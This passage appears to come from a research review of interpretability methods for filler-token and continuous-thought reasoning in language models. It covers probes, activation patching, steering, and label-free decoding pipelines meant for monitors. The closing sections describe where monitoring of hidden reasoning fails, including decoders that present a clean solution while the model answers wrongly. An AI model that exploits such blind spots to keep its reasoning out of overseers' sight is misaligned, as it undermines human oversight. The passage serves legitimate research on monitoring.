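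The equations also allow a comparison between filler and written reasoning, because each problem has a chain of intermediate values. The researchers averaged logit-lens readings over 500 problems in each of three conditions:

- With no filler, the whole chain appears at the answer position, with the early values in lower layers and the later ones higher up.
- With 25 dots, the values appear in the same order of layers, but spread across the dots.
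- With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

In this respect, filler computation looks more like an ordinary forward pass spread over extra positions than like written steps. We would expect this if filler adds width but no serial depth. However, the researchers describe this as a visual comparison on one task and don't claim that the model uses different algorithms with filler and with written reasoning.

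They also measured attention in DeepSeek V3 to see how information might travel from the question to the answer. Without filler, the answer position gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, peaking at layer 40. With filler, this fell to 3–4% at the same layer, while the dots received 13% when there were 10 of them and 18% when there were 100. The dots attended to the question and to one another. The answer position therefore seems to get much of its information about the question through the dots.

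But attention weights alone are weak evidence of this, because a model can attend to a position without getting anything useful from it. When Aswal and colleagues inserted thought positions into GPT-2 models that had never been trained with continuous thoughts, the position just before the answer still gave the inserted positions a substantial share of its attention.

### Why 56% is the baseline

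Baherwani and colleagues used linear probes to study filler in Qwen3-235B. The task was counting variables in code, on which every kind of filler had helped the model. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the filler sequence and trained a probe to predict the correct count from that average. The table shows probe accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Layer | No filler | Fibonacci numbers | Animal names |
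|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 59.3 |
| 30 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 67.3 |
| 45 | 41.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 |
| 60 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 65.3 |
| 75 | 56.0 | 54.7 | 70.0 |
| 90 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 69.3 |

The filler embeddings are the same for every question, so probes on the filler tokens start at chance. Any information about the answer has to come through attention in later layers.

With animal names, the probe reaches 70% at layer 75, where chance is 20%. This shows only that the hidden states contain information about the answer. The model also works on the question without filler, and a probe on those hidden states reaches 56% at the same layer. We should therefore estimate what the filler adds from the 14-point difference between the two probes. This comparison is inexact because a prompt without filler has no filler positions to average over, so its probe must read hidden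 states from somewhere else.

The test set also seems to have been small, since every percentage in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 150. If the researchers tested each probe on 150 questions, a difference of 14 points has p ≈ 0.01 in an unpaired test. Animal names lead at all six layers after the first, but the layers share the same questions, so the six results aren't independent.

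The probe, the task and the number of filler tokens are the same for Fibonacci numbers as for animal names. If the probe were doing all the counting itself, we would expect it to score about equally well with either filler. Its much higher score with animal names suggests that the model makes the answer easier to read there. Animal names also improved the model's own accuracy much more than Fibonacci numbers did. But Fibonacci numbers still improved it slightly, even though their probe scored slightly lower than the one without filler at layers 60, 75 and 90, so the probe doesn't capture everything that makes filler useful.

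The probe might also rely on the length of the code rather than a count of its variables. Code that assigns more variables is usually longer, so a hidden state that reflects only length would still help to predict the answer. Researchers could test this by comparing pieces of code that are equally long but have different numbers of variables. Baherwani and colleagues caution that the model may not use the information their probe finds.

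### Search patterns in Coconut

Researchers have used similar readings to argue that Coconut searches a graph in its continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues ended latent mode after a chosen number of thoughts on a ProsQA puzzle and made the model write the next step, which starts with "Every". The probabilities of the words that could follow show which categories the model favours. A category name usually has several tokens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. If the model gives "lem" a probability of 0.5 and then "pus" 0.8, the probability of "lempus" is 0.4.

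They interpret the results as a breadth-first search, which explores all routes one link at a time. In their account, early thoughts keep several routes open, and later thoughts eliminate those that don't lead to the target.

Aswal and colleagues tested this account across the ProsQA test set. After each thought, they added up the probabilities of the categories at the matching distance from the start and measured what share of the total went to categories that lead to the target. They reported results for up to four thoughts because only 26 puzzles were deep enough to test after five, and only three after six.

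Coconut on GPT-2 behaved as the search account predicts. As the number of thoughts grew, it put more probability on the correct categories and spread that probability over fewer of them. But pause-as-thought, which uses the same curriculum without feedback, showed the same pattern, and on Llama-3.2-1B its pattern was arguably clearer than Coconut's.

Disturbing the curriculum, by contrast, changed the pattern even though the feedback remained. In a GPT-2 Coconut model trained with mixed stages, the probability was high after the first thought and fell with depth. The curriculum therefore seems to matter more than the feedback. GPT-2 with no training on the task gave almost no probability to the candidate categories, so the reading method alone doesn't create the pattern.

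The curriculum could easily produce this pattern even if no search happens in the thoughts. In stage 2, for example, it trains both Coconut and pause-as-thought to write the third solution step after two thoughts or pause tokens. The test then has the model write that same step. The model can still attend to the question while writing, so it may work out the next category at that point. The probabilities therefore don't show that the thoughts contained the category.

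Applying the logit lens directly to the thoughts avoids this problem, but it gives little evidence that the models search. In the GPT-2 examples that Aswal and colleagues show for these puzzles, the top token at every thought is the marker that comes before the answer, for both Coconut and pause-as-thought. Both methods still solve the puzzles well. The lens could be missing categories that the model stores in some other form.

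A model that keeps several routes open must also assign some probability to routes that turn out to be wrong. Aswal and colleagues found that the total probability of all candidates stayed close to that of the correct ones, so the wrong ones received little. They note that *The Illusion of Superposition* attributes similar patterns to shortcuts and methods specific to the task. These results don't contradict Zhu and colleagues' proof that one continuous thought *can* represent every reachable node, but they make it less likely that the trained GPT-2 model does so on ProsQA.

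If every thought extended a search by one link, we would also expect the thoughts to change from step to step. Aswal and colleagues trained simple functions to predict each thought from the ones before it, and compared them with a rule that copies the previous thought. On ProsQA with GPT-2, no function did meaningfully better than copying for Coconut, CODI or pause-as-thought. Some change may still take place in a small part of the hidden state, because when they kept only the directions that most influenced the model's loss, a small network predicted the next thought better than copying did.

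On GSM8K, the thoughts of Coconut and CODI changed much more from step to step with GPT-2 than with Llama. With Llama, CODI's thoughts still changed, but Coconut's were almost static.

### Intermediate results in CODI

For school maths, the main claim is that CODI stores intermediate results in its thoughts. Shen and colleagues applied the model's output layer to these thoughts and found numbers from the written solution among the decoded tokens. Later researchers described thoughts that store results alternating with thoughts that compute the next one.

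Aswal and colleagues measured hit rate and step alignment on GSM8K. Hit rate is how often the decoded tokens match any intermediate value in the written solution, and step alignment is how often a thought matches the step in the same position. If three thoughts decode to 48, 12 and 39 and the solution's steps give 12, 48 and 39, all three thoughts are hits but only the third is aligned.

With GPT-2, pause-as-thought had a higher overall hit rate than CODI, although pause-as-thought uses no feedback. Ordinary and mixed-stage Coconut showed an alternation like CODI's, and so did a model trained only on written reasoning, once the researchers inserted thought positions. The original GPT-2 had a hit rate near zero. Training on written solutions may therefore be enough to produce decodable numbers, without CODI's method or any feedback.

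The high hit rate of pause-as-thought doesn't necessarily mean that its hits form a worked solution. In the examples that Aswal and colleagues show, the top token at most positions is the marker that precedes the answer, so the hits must come from the few remaining positions or from lower-ranked tokens. Step alignment also fell sharply at later steps in every model, including CODI, which is hard to reconcile with a scratchpad that holds the steps in order.

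The pattern also depends on the base model. With Llama, CODI's strict alternation disappeared, and no control showed a similar alternation. This CODI model still did much worse on GSM8K without its thoughts, so it evidently relied on them. Mixed-stage Coconut was the most accurate Llama model with thoughts, but its thoughts decoded to fewer intermediate values than those of the original Llama. It is a weaker example of unreadable reasoning than CODI because it hardly relied on its thoughts.

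## Changing hidden states to see whether the answer changes

Suppose we read 12 from a model's hidden states while it computes (7 + 5) × 4 − 9. If the model uses that 12 to get its answer, replacing it with 13 should change the answer from 39 to 43. Researchers test such predictions with activation patching, which copies hidden states, or cached keys and values, from one run of a model into another.

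### Moving the contents of the filler

In *Reading Between the Dots*, the researchers patched filler tokens in DeepSeek V3, using pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts. For example:

- The target question asks for the age at which Søren Kierkegaard died plus 96, which is 42 + 96 = 138.
- The donor question asks for the age at which Elizabeth I died plus 96, which is 69 + 96 = 165.

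The test has four steps.

1. Run the model on the donor question followed by 100 dots, and save the keys and values at the dots in every layer.
2. Run the model on the target question followed by 100 dots.
3. Overwrite the keys and values at the target's dots with the donor's. Leave those of the target question as they are.
4. Let the model predict the next token, and check how highly it ranks the donor's answer, 165.

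The swap changes only the hidden states at the dots and leaves the text the same. Across 500 pairs, it typically raised the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11. It would have made no difference if those hidden states had nothing to do with the question. The model gave the donor's answer outright in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of pairs where it had originally got the donor question right and the target question wrong. The effect also appeared when the filler was counting instead of dots, and it grew as the filler got longer.

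The researchers then repeated the test on systems of equations, where the model has to compute the intermediate value instead of recalling it. The 409 pairs used the same arithmetic but had different values for the variable in the question. The donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model gave it as its answer in 6% of pairs.

### What a partial effect means

After the swap, the question is about Kierkegaard while the dots carry information about Elizabeth I. If the dots alone determined the answer, the model would nearly always give the donor's answer. It usually doesn't, probably because the target question is still in the cache and the model can read it directly. The 13% is therefore how often the model follows the dots when they conflict with the question. This conflict never arises in normal use, so the figure doesn't measure the share of the reasoning that happens in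 the filler.

A change in rank is easier to detect than a change of answer, but it is a rougher measure. DeepSeek V3's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, and only a few hundred are plausible answers to these sums, so rank 96 may mean that the model gave the donor's answer no special weight. Rank 11 is a clear improvement, but the token at rank 1 can still have nearly all the probability.

The swap also produces errors. On the equations, it changed the answer in 35% of pairs, and in about 28% of all pairs the new answer was neither the original nor the donor's. Confusion from mixing two questions could explain those errors, but it doesn't easily explain why the donor's number in particular rises by more than 200 ranks.

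### Which positions matter

Two-fact addition allows a finer test because the logit lens decodes the two numbers at partly different dots. The donor and target questions share one element and differ in the other, such as tungsten plus carbon (80) and iron plus carbon (32). The researchers copied the donor's hidden states into the target run at all 53 filler positions, only at those where the lens had decoded the differing number in more than 15% of examples, or only at the remaining ones.

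| Number that differs | Positions copied | Rise of the donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 ranks | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where the lens finds it | 65 ranks | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 ranks | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 ranks | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where the lens finds it | 49 ranks | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 ranks | 0.2% |

For the first number, swapping 12 positions produces 93% of the shift that swapping all 53 produces. The separate shifts from the 12 positions and the other 41 add up to 77 ranks, more than the full swap produces, so the percentages aren't shares of a whole. Even so, the contrast between the two groups is good evidence that the lens readings show something the model uses. Stricter thresholds left fewer positions, and the effect was less concentrated in them, so each number seems to be spread over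 several dots.

These pairs contain only questions that the model answered correctly, and DeepSeek V3 gets only about a quarter of two-fact questions right. The test therefore doesn't show whether the filler works the same way on questions the model gets wrong.

### Patching one kind of filler into another

Baherwani and colleagues used patching to ask why animal names help Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code much more than Fibonacci numbers do. They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers as filler, but at one layer they replaced the hidden states of the whole filler sequence with those from a run with animal names. They then measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

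recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

If the model scored 60% with Fibonacci numbers, 70% with animal names and 69% after patching, for example, recovery would be 0.9. The real values were:

| Layer patched | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit of animal names emerges in the early layers. But patching at layer 0 is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names in the text, because the hidden states there contain little besides the token embeddings. All the later layers then work from the animal states, so we would expect high recovery from early patches whatever the model does with the filler.

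The decline after layer 30 is more informative because a patch can help only if it comes before later positions have received the information they use from the filler tokens. Much of this transfer appears to happen between about layers 30 and 70. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that early states may affect later computation without containing any useful result.

Patching a single filler position recovered none of the benefit, so the benefit depends on many positions. The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. This may be because later filler tokens can attend to earlier ones, but not the reverse.

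### Filler that cannot see the question

Attention masking restricts which text the filler positions can attend to, whereas patching changes what those positions contain. On four-digit multiplication with no worked examples, Baherwani and colleagues used masking to stop the filler from attending to any earlier text, including the question.

| Condition | Accuracy | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
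| No filler | 57.3% | – |
| Counting | 60.9% | +0.630 |
| Counting, unable to read earlier text | 60.7% | +0.641 |

The mask prevents the filler positions from accessing the two numbers the model must multiply, so these positions can't do any of the multiplication, but nearly all of the gain remains.

The gain in accuracy is small, and with 1,000 problems an unpaired test gives p ≈ 0.10. The log-probabilities make the result more convincing. An increase of 0.63 means the correct answer typically became almost twice as likely, with or without the mask. In a separate set of runs with a lower baseline, the model scored 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with counting and 48.8% with masked counting. We can't compare scores between the two sets, but masking didn't remove the gain in either.

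In other runs, the researchers blocked one connection at a time. Blocking the filler tokens' access to the question lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and blocking their access to one another lowered it by 2.7 points. Both changes could be due to chance. With ten worked examples and random numbers as filler, blocking access to the question also made no clear difference.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the remaining gain comes from a shift in attention or from the changed positions of the tokens. For instance, the position that produces the answer now divides its attention among more tokens, and what it takes from the filler could improve its computation. Shi and colleagues proposed a similar effect for slashes placed before a question.

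### Why the two papers differ

In DeepSeek V3, the filler contains information about the question, and changing that information can change the answer. In Qwen3-235B, filler can improve accuracy even when it contains no such information. These findings are compatible because the models, tasks and interventions differ. The transplant tests whether the answer depends on what the filler contains, while the mask tests whether the gain in accuracy depends on the filler having access to the question.

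Neither group tried the other's intervention. A transplant shows that DeepSeek V3 reads its dots, but not that this explains its 30-point gain on the equations. Researchers could test that by masking attention from the dots to the question. If the gain disappeared, it must depend on information that the dots take from the question. If much of it remained, part of the gain would need another explanation, even though the evidence for hidden computation is strongest in this model.

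### Tracing the effect of continuous thoughts

Aswal and colleagues applied a version of patching called causal tracing to GPT-2 models trained with continuous thoughts or pause tokens. A clean run uses the original question. A corrupted run uses another question with a different answer. A patched run also uses the other question, but with some hidden states copied from the clean run. The indirect effect (IE) measures how far the copied states restore the original output:

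IE = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a run's token probabilities are from those of the clean run. It is the sum, over every possible token, of the clean probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the clean probability to the other run's probability. Aswal and colleagues average it over the tokens of the answer.

Suppose the original answer is 39, the other question's answer is 52, and the model gives no probability to anything else.

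| Run | Probability of 39 | Probability of 52 | KL | IE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| Corrupted | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Patched at one thought | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Patched at all thoughts | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

An IE of 1 means full recovery, and a negative value means the patch made things worse. In this invented case, patching one thought gives an IE of 0.55, but 52 is still the more probable answer, so a large effect on the probabilities doesn't guarantee a different answer.

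On ProsQA, patching the thoughts recovered almost nothing in any of the models, while patching the question's positions recovered a great deal. This goes further than showing that the models stay accurate without their thoughts, because a model might reach the answer another way when its thoughts are removed. In the patching test, the thoughts are present but support a different answer from the question, and the models give the answer that the question supports.

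On GSM8K, each thought had a small effect on its own, but in Coconut, mixed-stage Coconut and CODI, patching all six together recovered more of the original output than any other patch. So the thoughts could largely override a question that pointed to a different answer. In pause-as-thought, patching all the pause tokens together also recovered the most, though only in the later layers. A position can carry information that affects the answer even when the model doesn't feed its hidden states back in as input.

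### Changing one thought at a time

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared individual thoughts by setting one at a time to zero, letting the model recompute the later ones, and counting how often the final answer changed. They tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B.

On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more, depending on which thought was replaced with zeros. On CommonsenseQA, the share mostly stayed below 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and stronger base models were less sensitive than weaker ones. In several cases, replacing a thought in the middle changed the most answers. These figures count every changed answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. As in the chess experiment, some answers may also have changed because an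 all-zero vector is an unusual input for the model.

Li and colleagues also measured how a change to one thought affects what the model would answer if it stopped at a later one. In models trained on written reasoning, each step mostly influenced the next. With continuous thoughts, the strongest influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early thought to the last. This is possible because each thought can attend to all the earlier ones through the KV cache.

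If influence skips steps, a model with six thoughts may not be using all the serial depth they provide. But the researchers' diagrams show only the strongest link from each thought, so a weaker step-by-step chain could exist too. The comparison with written reasoning is also inexact, because the researchers represented each written step by the hidden state at its last token, and the step's other tokens may carry the same information.

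### A few sensitive directions

The effect of a thought may also be concentrated in one part of the vector. To find that part, Aswal and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss for each thought, which shows how small changes to the vector would affect the model's error. From the gradients for many questions, they extracted the main directions, keeping enough to account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. They then made this part of each thought weaker or stronger:

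new thought = h + (α − 1) × h_B

Here h is the thought and h_B is the part of it that lies along the sensitive directions. Suppose h = (3, 4, 10) and only the first number is sensitive, so h_B = (3, 0, 0). Setting α to 0 removes that part and gives (0, 4, 10), while setting α to 2 doubles that part and gives (6, 4, 10). As a control, the researchers repeated this with an equal number of random directions.

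On GSM8K, removing the sensitive directions made every model less accurate, while removing random ones had no effect. Some difference was expected, because the researchers had chosen the sensitive directions for their effect on the loss. But the fact that removing random directions did no harm suggests that much of each vector has little influence on the answer. Strong amplification was less informative on this task, because amplifying random directions changed about as many answers as amplifying sensitive ones.

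On ProsQA, the models stayed accurate without the sensitive directions, but strongly amplifying those directions changed more answers than the random control did in both Coconut and pause-as-thought. Aswal and colleagues therefore describe the influence of thoughts as a matter of degree. Mixed-stage Coconut was an exception in that it lost about 4 points without its thoughts, but the researchers found no small set of directions that explained the loss.

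On GSM8K, the sensitive directions also changed from one thought to the next, and they changed most in CODI, so a method for reading or editing one thought may not work on the next.

### Steering thoughts to improve answers

If researchers understand what a thought does, they might be able to correct it. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, using Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much larger than those in the tracing experiments. They changed the hidden states while the model was running, without training the model itself any further.

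They tried five ways of changing the hidden states. The first uses a linear map trained to predict the hidden states of written reasoning from continuous thoughts, and turns the average of the last two thoughts towards the map's prediction. The second turns the second thought towards the final thought from a similar training problem. The third moves the second thought in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. The fourth pulls hidden states closer to word embeddings, and the fifth pulls them towards states that a small network scores as closer to a solution.

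All five methods improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points on three sets of maths problems and one set of general-knowledge questions. With Qwen3-8B, for example, the linear map raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 50.4% to 51.9% and CODI's from 62.1% to 63.5%.

All 120 comparisons in the paper show a gain. If steering did nothing, we would expect about as many losses as gains. But with true gains of only about a point, we would still expect some losses by chance, and the paper gives no error bars or repeated runs. The researchers chose the strength of each edit on Qwen3-8B with Coconut, using what they describe as a validation set from GSM8K. The scores they list for that set match the main GSM8K results, so the gains for that model may be somewhat too high. They used the same settings for the other models and tasks.

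The method that makes the correct answer more likely also needs to be given that answer, and the paper doesn't explain where it would come from for a test question. The linear map doesn't have this problem, and its gains are similar, at 0.7 to 1.5 points, so it provides the best evidence that steering can help. A useful control would be to turn the thoughts by the same amount in a random direction.

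Chang and colleagues also tested what the thoughts normally contribute. Removing all of them changed 10.7% of answers, while editing one early thought changed 21.5% or 24.1%, depending on the method. An edit can therefore affect more answers than the thoughts normally do. The editing results show that the model responds to changes in an early thought, but they are weak evidence that the thought usually controls the answer.

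They also replaced all the thoughts for one question with those for another, the donor, which they interpret as transferring a plan. Only 2.5% of answers changed. They report that 48.3% of the effects were toward the donor's answer. If this is the share of cases in which that answer became more likely, it is no better than chance.

### What a changed answer leaves open

Many interventions create states that the model would never produce on its own, such as when dots taken from one question are placed after the text of another, or when a thought is amplified a hundredfold. Aswal and colleagues therefore treat an effect on the answer as necessary but not sufficient evidence for a proposed mechanism. A lack of effect can also mislead if the model has another way to reach the answer.

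A successful transplant can also have several explanations. In the Kierkegaard example, the dots might carry Elizabeth I's age, 69, which the model then adds to 96, or they might carry the sum, 165, which the model copies. Both would produce the same answer because the two questions add the same number.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using a donor question with a different number to add, such as Elizabeth I's age plus 40. If the dots carry the age, the transplant should push the model towards 69 + 96 = 165. If they carry the finished sum, it should push the model towards 69 + 40 = 109. If both answers became more likely, that would suggest that the dots carry both the age and the sum to some degree.

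## Turning hidden states into text, and why the text is not a transcript

Researchers usually need to know what they are looking for, such as the number 12, to use a lens or a probe. Someone monitoring a model often doesn't know, so they need a method that translates the hidden states into text describing what the model is working on, which a person or another model can then check.

### A pipeline that needs no labels

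*Reading Between the Dots* describes such a method for filler tokens. It requires no training and no list of correct intermediate values.

1. Run the model on a question followed by filler, and save the hidden state at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers.
3. At each layer and position, subtract each token's average probability over all the questions in the set.
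4. Add up what remains for each token over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
5. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

The subtraction removes tokens that appear for every question. Suppose the lens gives "Filler" a probability of 30% at some position for every question, and gives "79" a probability of 5% for one question but 0.2% on average. After subtraction, "Filler" scores zero and "79" scores 4.8 percentage points. With ten dots as filler, this step raised one judge's accuracy on two-fact addition from 73.8% to 82.4%. When the filler is a count, though, the averages include many numbers, and subtracting them can hide numbers that matter. The step also needs a set of similar questions with the same filler, which a monitor checking one unusual request wouldn't have.

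One list from two-fact addition starts with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler", "93", a Chinese phrase for "number five", "5" and "Np". Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93, so the judge can reasonably guess 5 and 93.

The judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw neither the question nor the model's answer. Each gave its best guess and up to ten alternatives, and the researchers counted a success if the correct value was among the first two guesses. On two-fact addition, the first two guesses had to be the two facts. The table shows the percentage of successes on questions the model answered correctly. For the results without a judge, the researchers checked whether the correct value was among the two highest-scoring tokens of the right type, such as numbers.

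| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

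Allowing two guesses makes a large difference when there is only one value to find. Sonnet's first guess was correct 83.7% of the time on one-fact addition, while the correct value was the highest-scoring number for only 55% of problems on the equations.

The judge's prompt also contains hints. For two-fact addition, it states that the model was doing a calculation and asks for exactly two numbers. When the researchers told the judges they were looking for a city, accuracy rose by up to 11 points for Sonnet and 13 for Haiku. A monitor would often lack such hints.

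### What the judge contributes

A judge could do well by guessing common answers. To rule this out, the researchers gave it the token list from a different question, and accuracy fell to about 1%, so the lists do contain information about their own questions.

They then changed the lists for two-fact addition in two ways. Removing everything except numbers reduced Sonnet's accuracy on DeepSeek V3 from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as using no judge. On Kimi K2, it fell from 90.0% to 73.1%. When they instead kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, accuracy fell to 39.2% on DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% on Kimi K2. The researchers conclude that the judge uses words such as "boron" to select the right numbers from the list, and doesn't generate its own.

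That can't be the whole explanation. In the second test, the correct numbers no longer appeared in the list as numerals, yet Sonnet still named both of them for 39% of the DeepSeek questions. It may have found a few in Chinese number words, which the researchers left in. But it can also turn "boron" into 5 by recalling the element's atomic number, without using the list.

The question names both elements, so "boron" in the filler's hidden states may show only that the model copied the word from the question, not that it recalled the number 5. If the judge then writes "5", it adds a step the model may never have taken. With the full list, Sonnet can use both the numbers and its own knowledge, so we can't tell how many of its successes depended on each.

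The equations provide cleaner evidence. Their variables have nonsense names, so a judge has no context to use, and neither judge did meaningfully better than the 82.1% the researchers got without one. Here the pipeline recovers a value that the model must have computed from the question, with almost no help from the judge.

### Looking for a known solution in continuous thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions, rather than single values, in the continuous thoughts of Coconut and CODI models trained on GSM8K. At each thought, they took the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest. They then worked backwards from the answer, checking whether the numbers used in each step appeared before its result.

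In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut on GPT-2, the first position shows 3 and 10, and the next shows 30. A later position shows 5 and 8, followed by 40, and the last shows 70. The search therefore finds the whole solution, apart from the plus and times signs, which these models rarely encode in a form the lens can read.

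For this model, the search found the standard solution for 54% of correct answers. It found a solution for 65% when other known solutions also counted, and for 93% when it could take the starting numbers from the question instead of finding them in the thoughts. For the other three models, it found a solution for 65% to 71% of correct answers when it could take the starting numbers from the question, but for only 8% to 17% when all the numbers had to appear in the thoughts. Those models mostly encode results, and the search fills in the rest of each equation from the question.

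As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-ranked tokens for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They tried five solutions for each question and found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time, so the tokens don't contain just any solution. But a solution to another problem is easy to rule out because it usually has different numbers and a different answer. Wrong solutions built from the question's own numbers would be a stricter control.

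Success also fell as solutions got longer, from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones with Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% with CODI on GPT-2. Longer solutions give the search more chances to miss a step, but the models may also be worse at keeping so many results.

Some failures occur because the model solves the problem in a way that isn't on the list. In another problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 36 and Rani has 46. The listed solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. Coconut's thoughts show 36, 46 and 122 but not 76, so it may have added all three numbers at once.

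### Finding a trace without knowing the solution

A monitor won't usually have a list of correct solutions, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that doesn't need one. It assumes that the highest-ranked whole number at each thought is the result of a step, then searches for a way to produce that number by combining two or three others with the four basic operations. These numbers can come from earlier results, the question or the highest-ranked numbers at an earlier position.

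Many numbers can be produced in several ways, so the method tests each candidate step by changing the question. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the number of medals given out is ten times their combined total. One thought in CODI on Llama decodes to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 22 + 5 − 10. The table shows the value each calculation would give when one number in the question changes.

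| Change to the question | Prediction of 22 − 5 | Prediction of 22 + 5 − 10 | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The first two changes can't distinguish between the candidates, but the last two clearly favour 22 − 5. The method then adds the steps 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390 to complete the trace.

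Dilgren and Wiegreffe run three checks on each candidate and report results for requiring one, two or all three to succeed. Requiring only one is too lenient, because 22 + 5 − 10 would pass, but requiring all three can reject a correct step if the model makes a mistake on the changed question. For example, when Izzy has 6 fewer medals than Ali, the thought correctly decodes to 16, but a later thought decodes to 40 instead of 38, and the model answers 400 instead of 380. In the original problem, the final multiplication passed two of its three checks, so the full trace passes if two checks are required but fails if all three are.

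On 460 suitable problems, the method found a verified trace for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when one check had to succeed, 84% when two had to and 67% when three had to. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. Coconut's rates were up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2, while the base model made little difference to CODI's. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the success rate on correct answers across the models as a majority in one place and nearly a majority in another.

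They suggest that the absence of a verified trace could be a sign that an answer is wrong. This may be useful in practice, but a missing trace doesn't mean the model reasoned in some alien way. A model that miscalculates the original problem will probably miscalculate some of the changed versions too, and then even a correctly decoded step fails its checks.

The checks are stronger evidence than the search for known solutions, because they test a prediction about a new question. But changing the question changes the whole computation, so a decoded number can change with the question without affecting the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore don't claim that the model uses the traces they find.

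The method also works only on certain problems. Every step must have a single-token result, the operations must come from a short known list, and the numbers must all differ. Each step must also depend on something in the question that the experimenter can change, which excludes steps that only recall a fact. Logic puzzles are hard to study this way because many of their steps have the same result, such as "true". Coconut and CODI were trained on written solutions, which may be why their thoughts are readable at all.

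### Decoders that write whole solutions

Other researchers train a decoder to write out the hidden reasoning. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for Discrete Latent Reasoning, a method that replaces continuous thoughts with tokens from a new vocabulary. To create the vocabulary, they turn written solutions into images, compress the images into vectors, and group similar vectors, so that each group becomes a token. They then train the language model to produce these tokens before its answer, and a decoder to turn the tokens back into the written solution.

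In the first part of this training, the decoder's errors don't affect the language model, so the decoder can't change how the model reasons. During the later reinforcement learning, it can. The decoder turns the model's tokens into text, and a second language model reads the text and the question. The first model gets an extra reward if the second answers correctly. This favours tokens that decode to a helpful solution, but the second model might have answered correctly without the text. Neither part of the training checks whether the first model's own answer depends on the decoded solution.

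*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) introduces FLaRe, a method that compresses a written solution into eight vectors. To answer a new question, the model refines random noise into eight such vectors, usually in 20 steps. It then answers from the question and the vectors. A separate decoder can write the vectors out as equations or prose.

On GSM8K, the finished model answered 59.1% of questions correctly, but 62.6% of the decoded solutions ended in the correct answer. Before the final stage of training, the figures were 55.3% and 61.3%. So for at least 3.5% of questions, the finished model answered wrongly but the decoded solution ended in the correct answer, and a monitor reading that solution would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

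Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder writes one token at a time and can turn a slightly wrong vector into a well-formed solution. Its training encourages this, because they randomly replaced some words in the input solutions and added noise to the vectors, but still trained the decoder to reproduce the clean solution. This makes the system more robust, since the model's own vectors are never exactly right, but it also teaches the decoder to correct errors that a monitor might want to see.

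A decoder that sees the question can solve even more of the problem itself. In one comparison, a decoder that wrote equations from the vectors alone was 7 points more accurate than the model's own answers, and one that wrote prose and also saw the question was 13.5 points more accurate. The two decoders were also trained differently, so seeing the question may not explain the whole difference.

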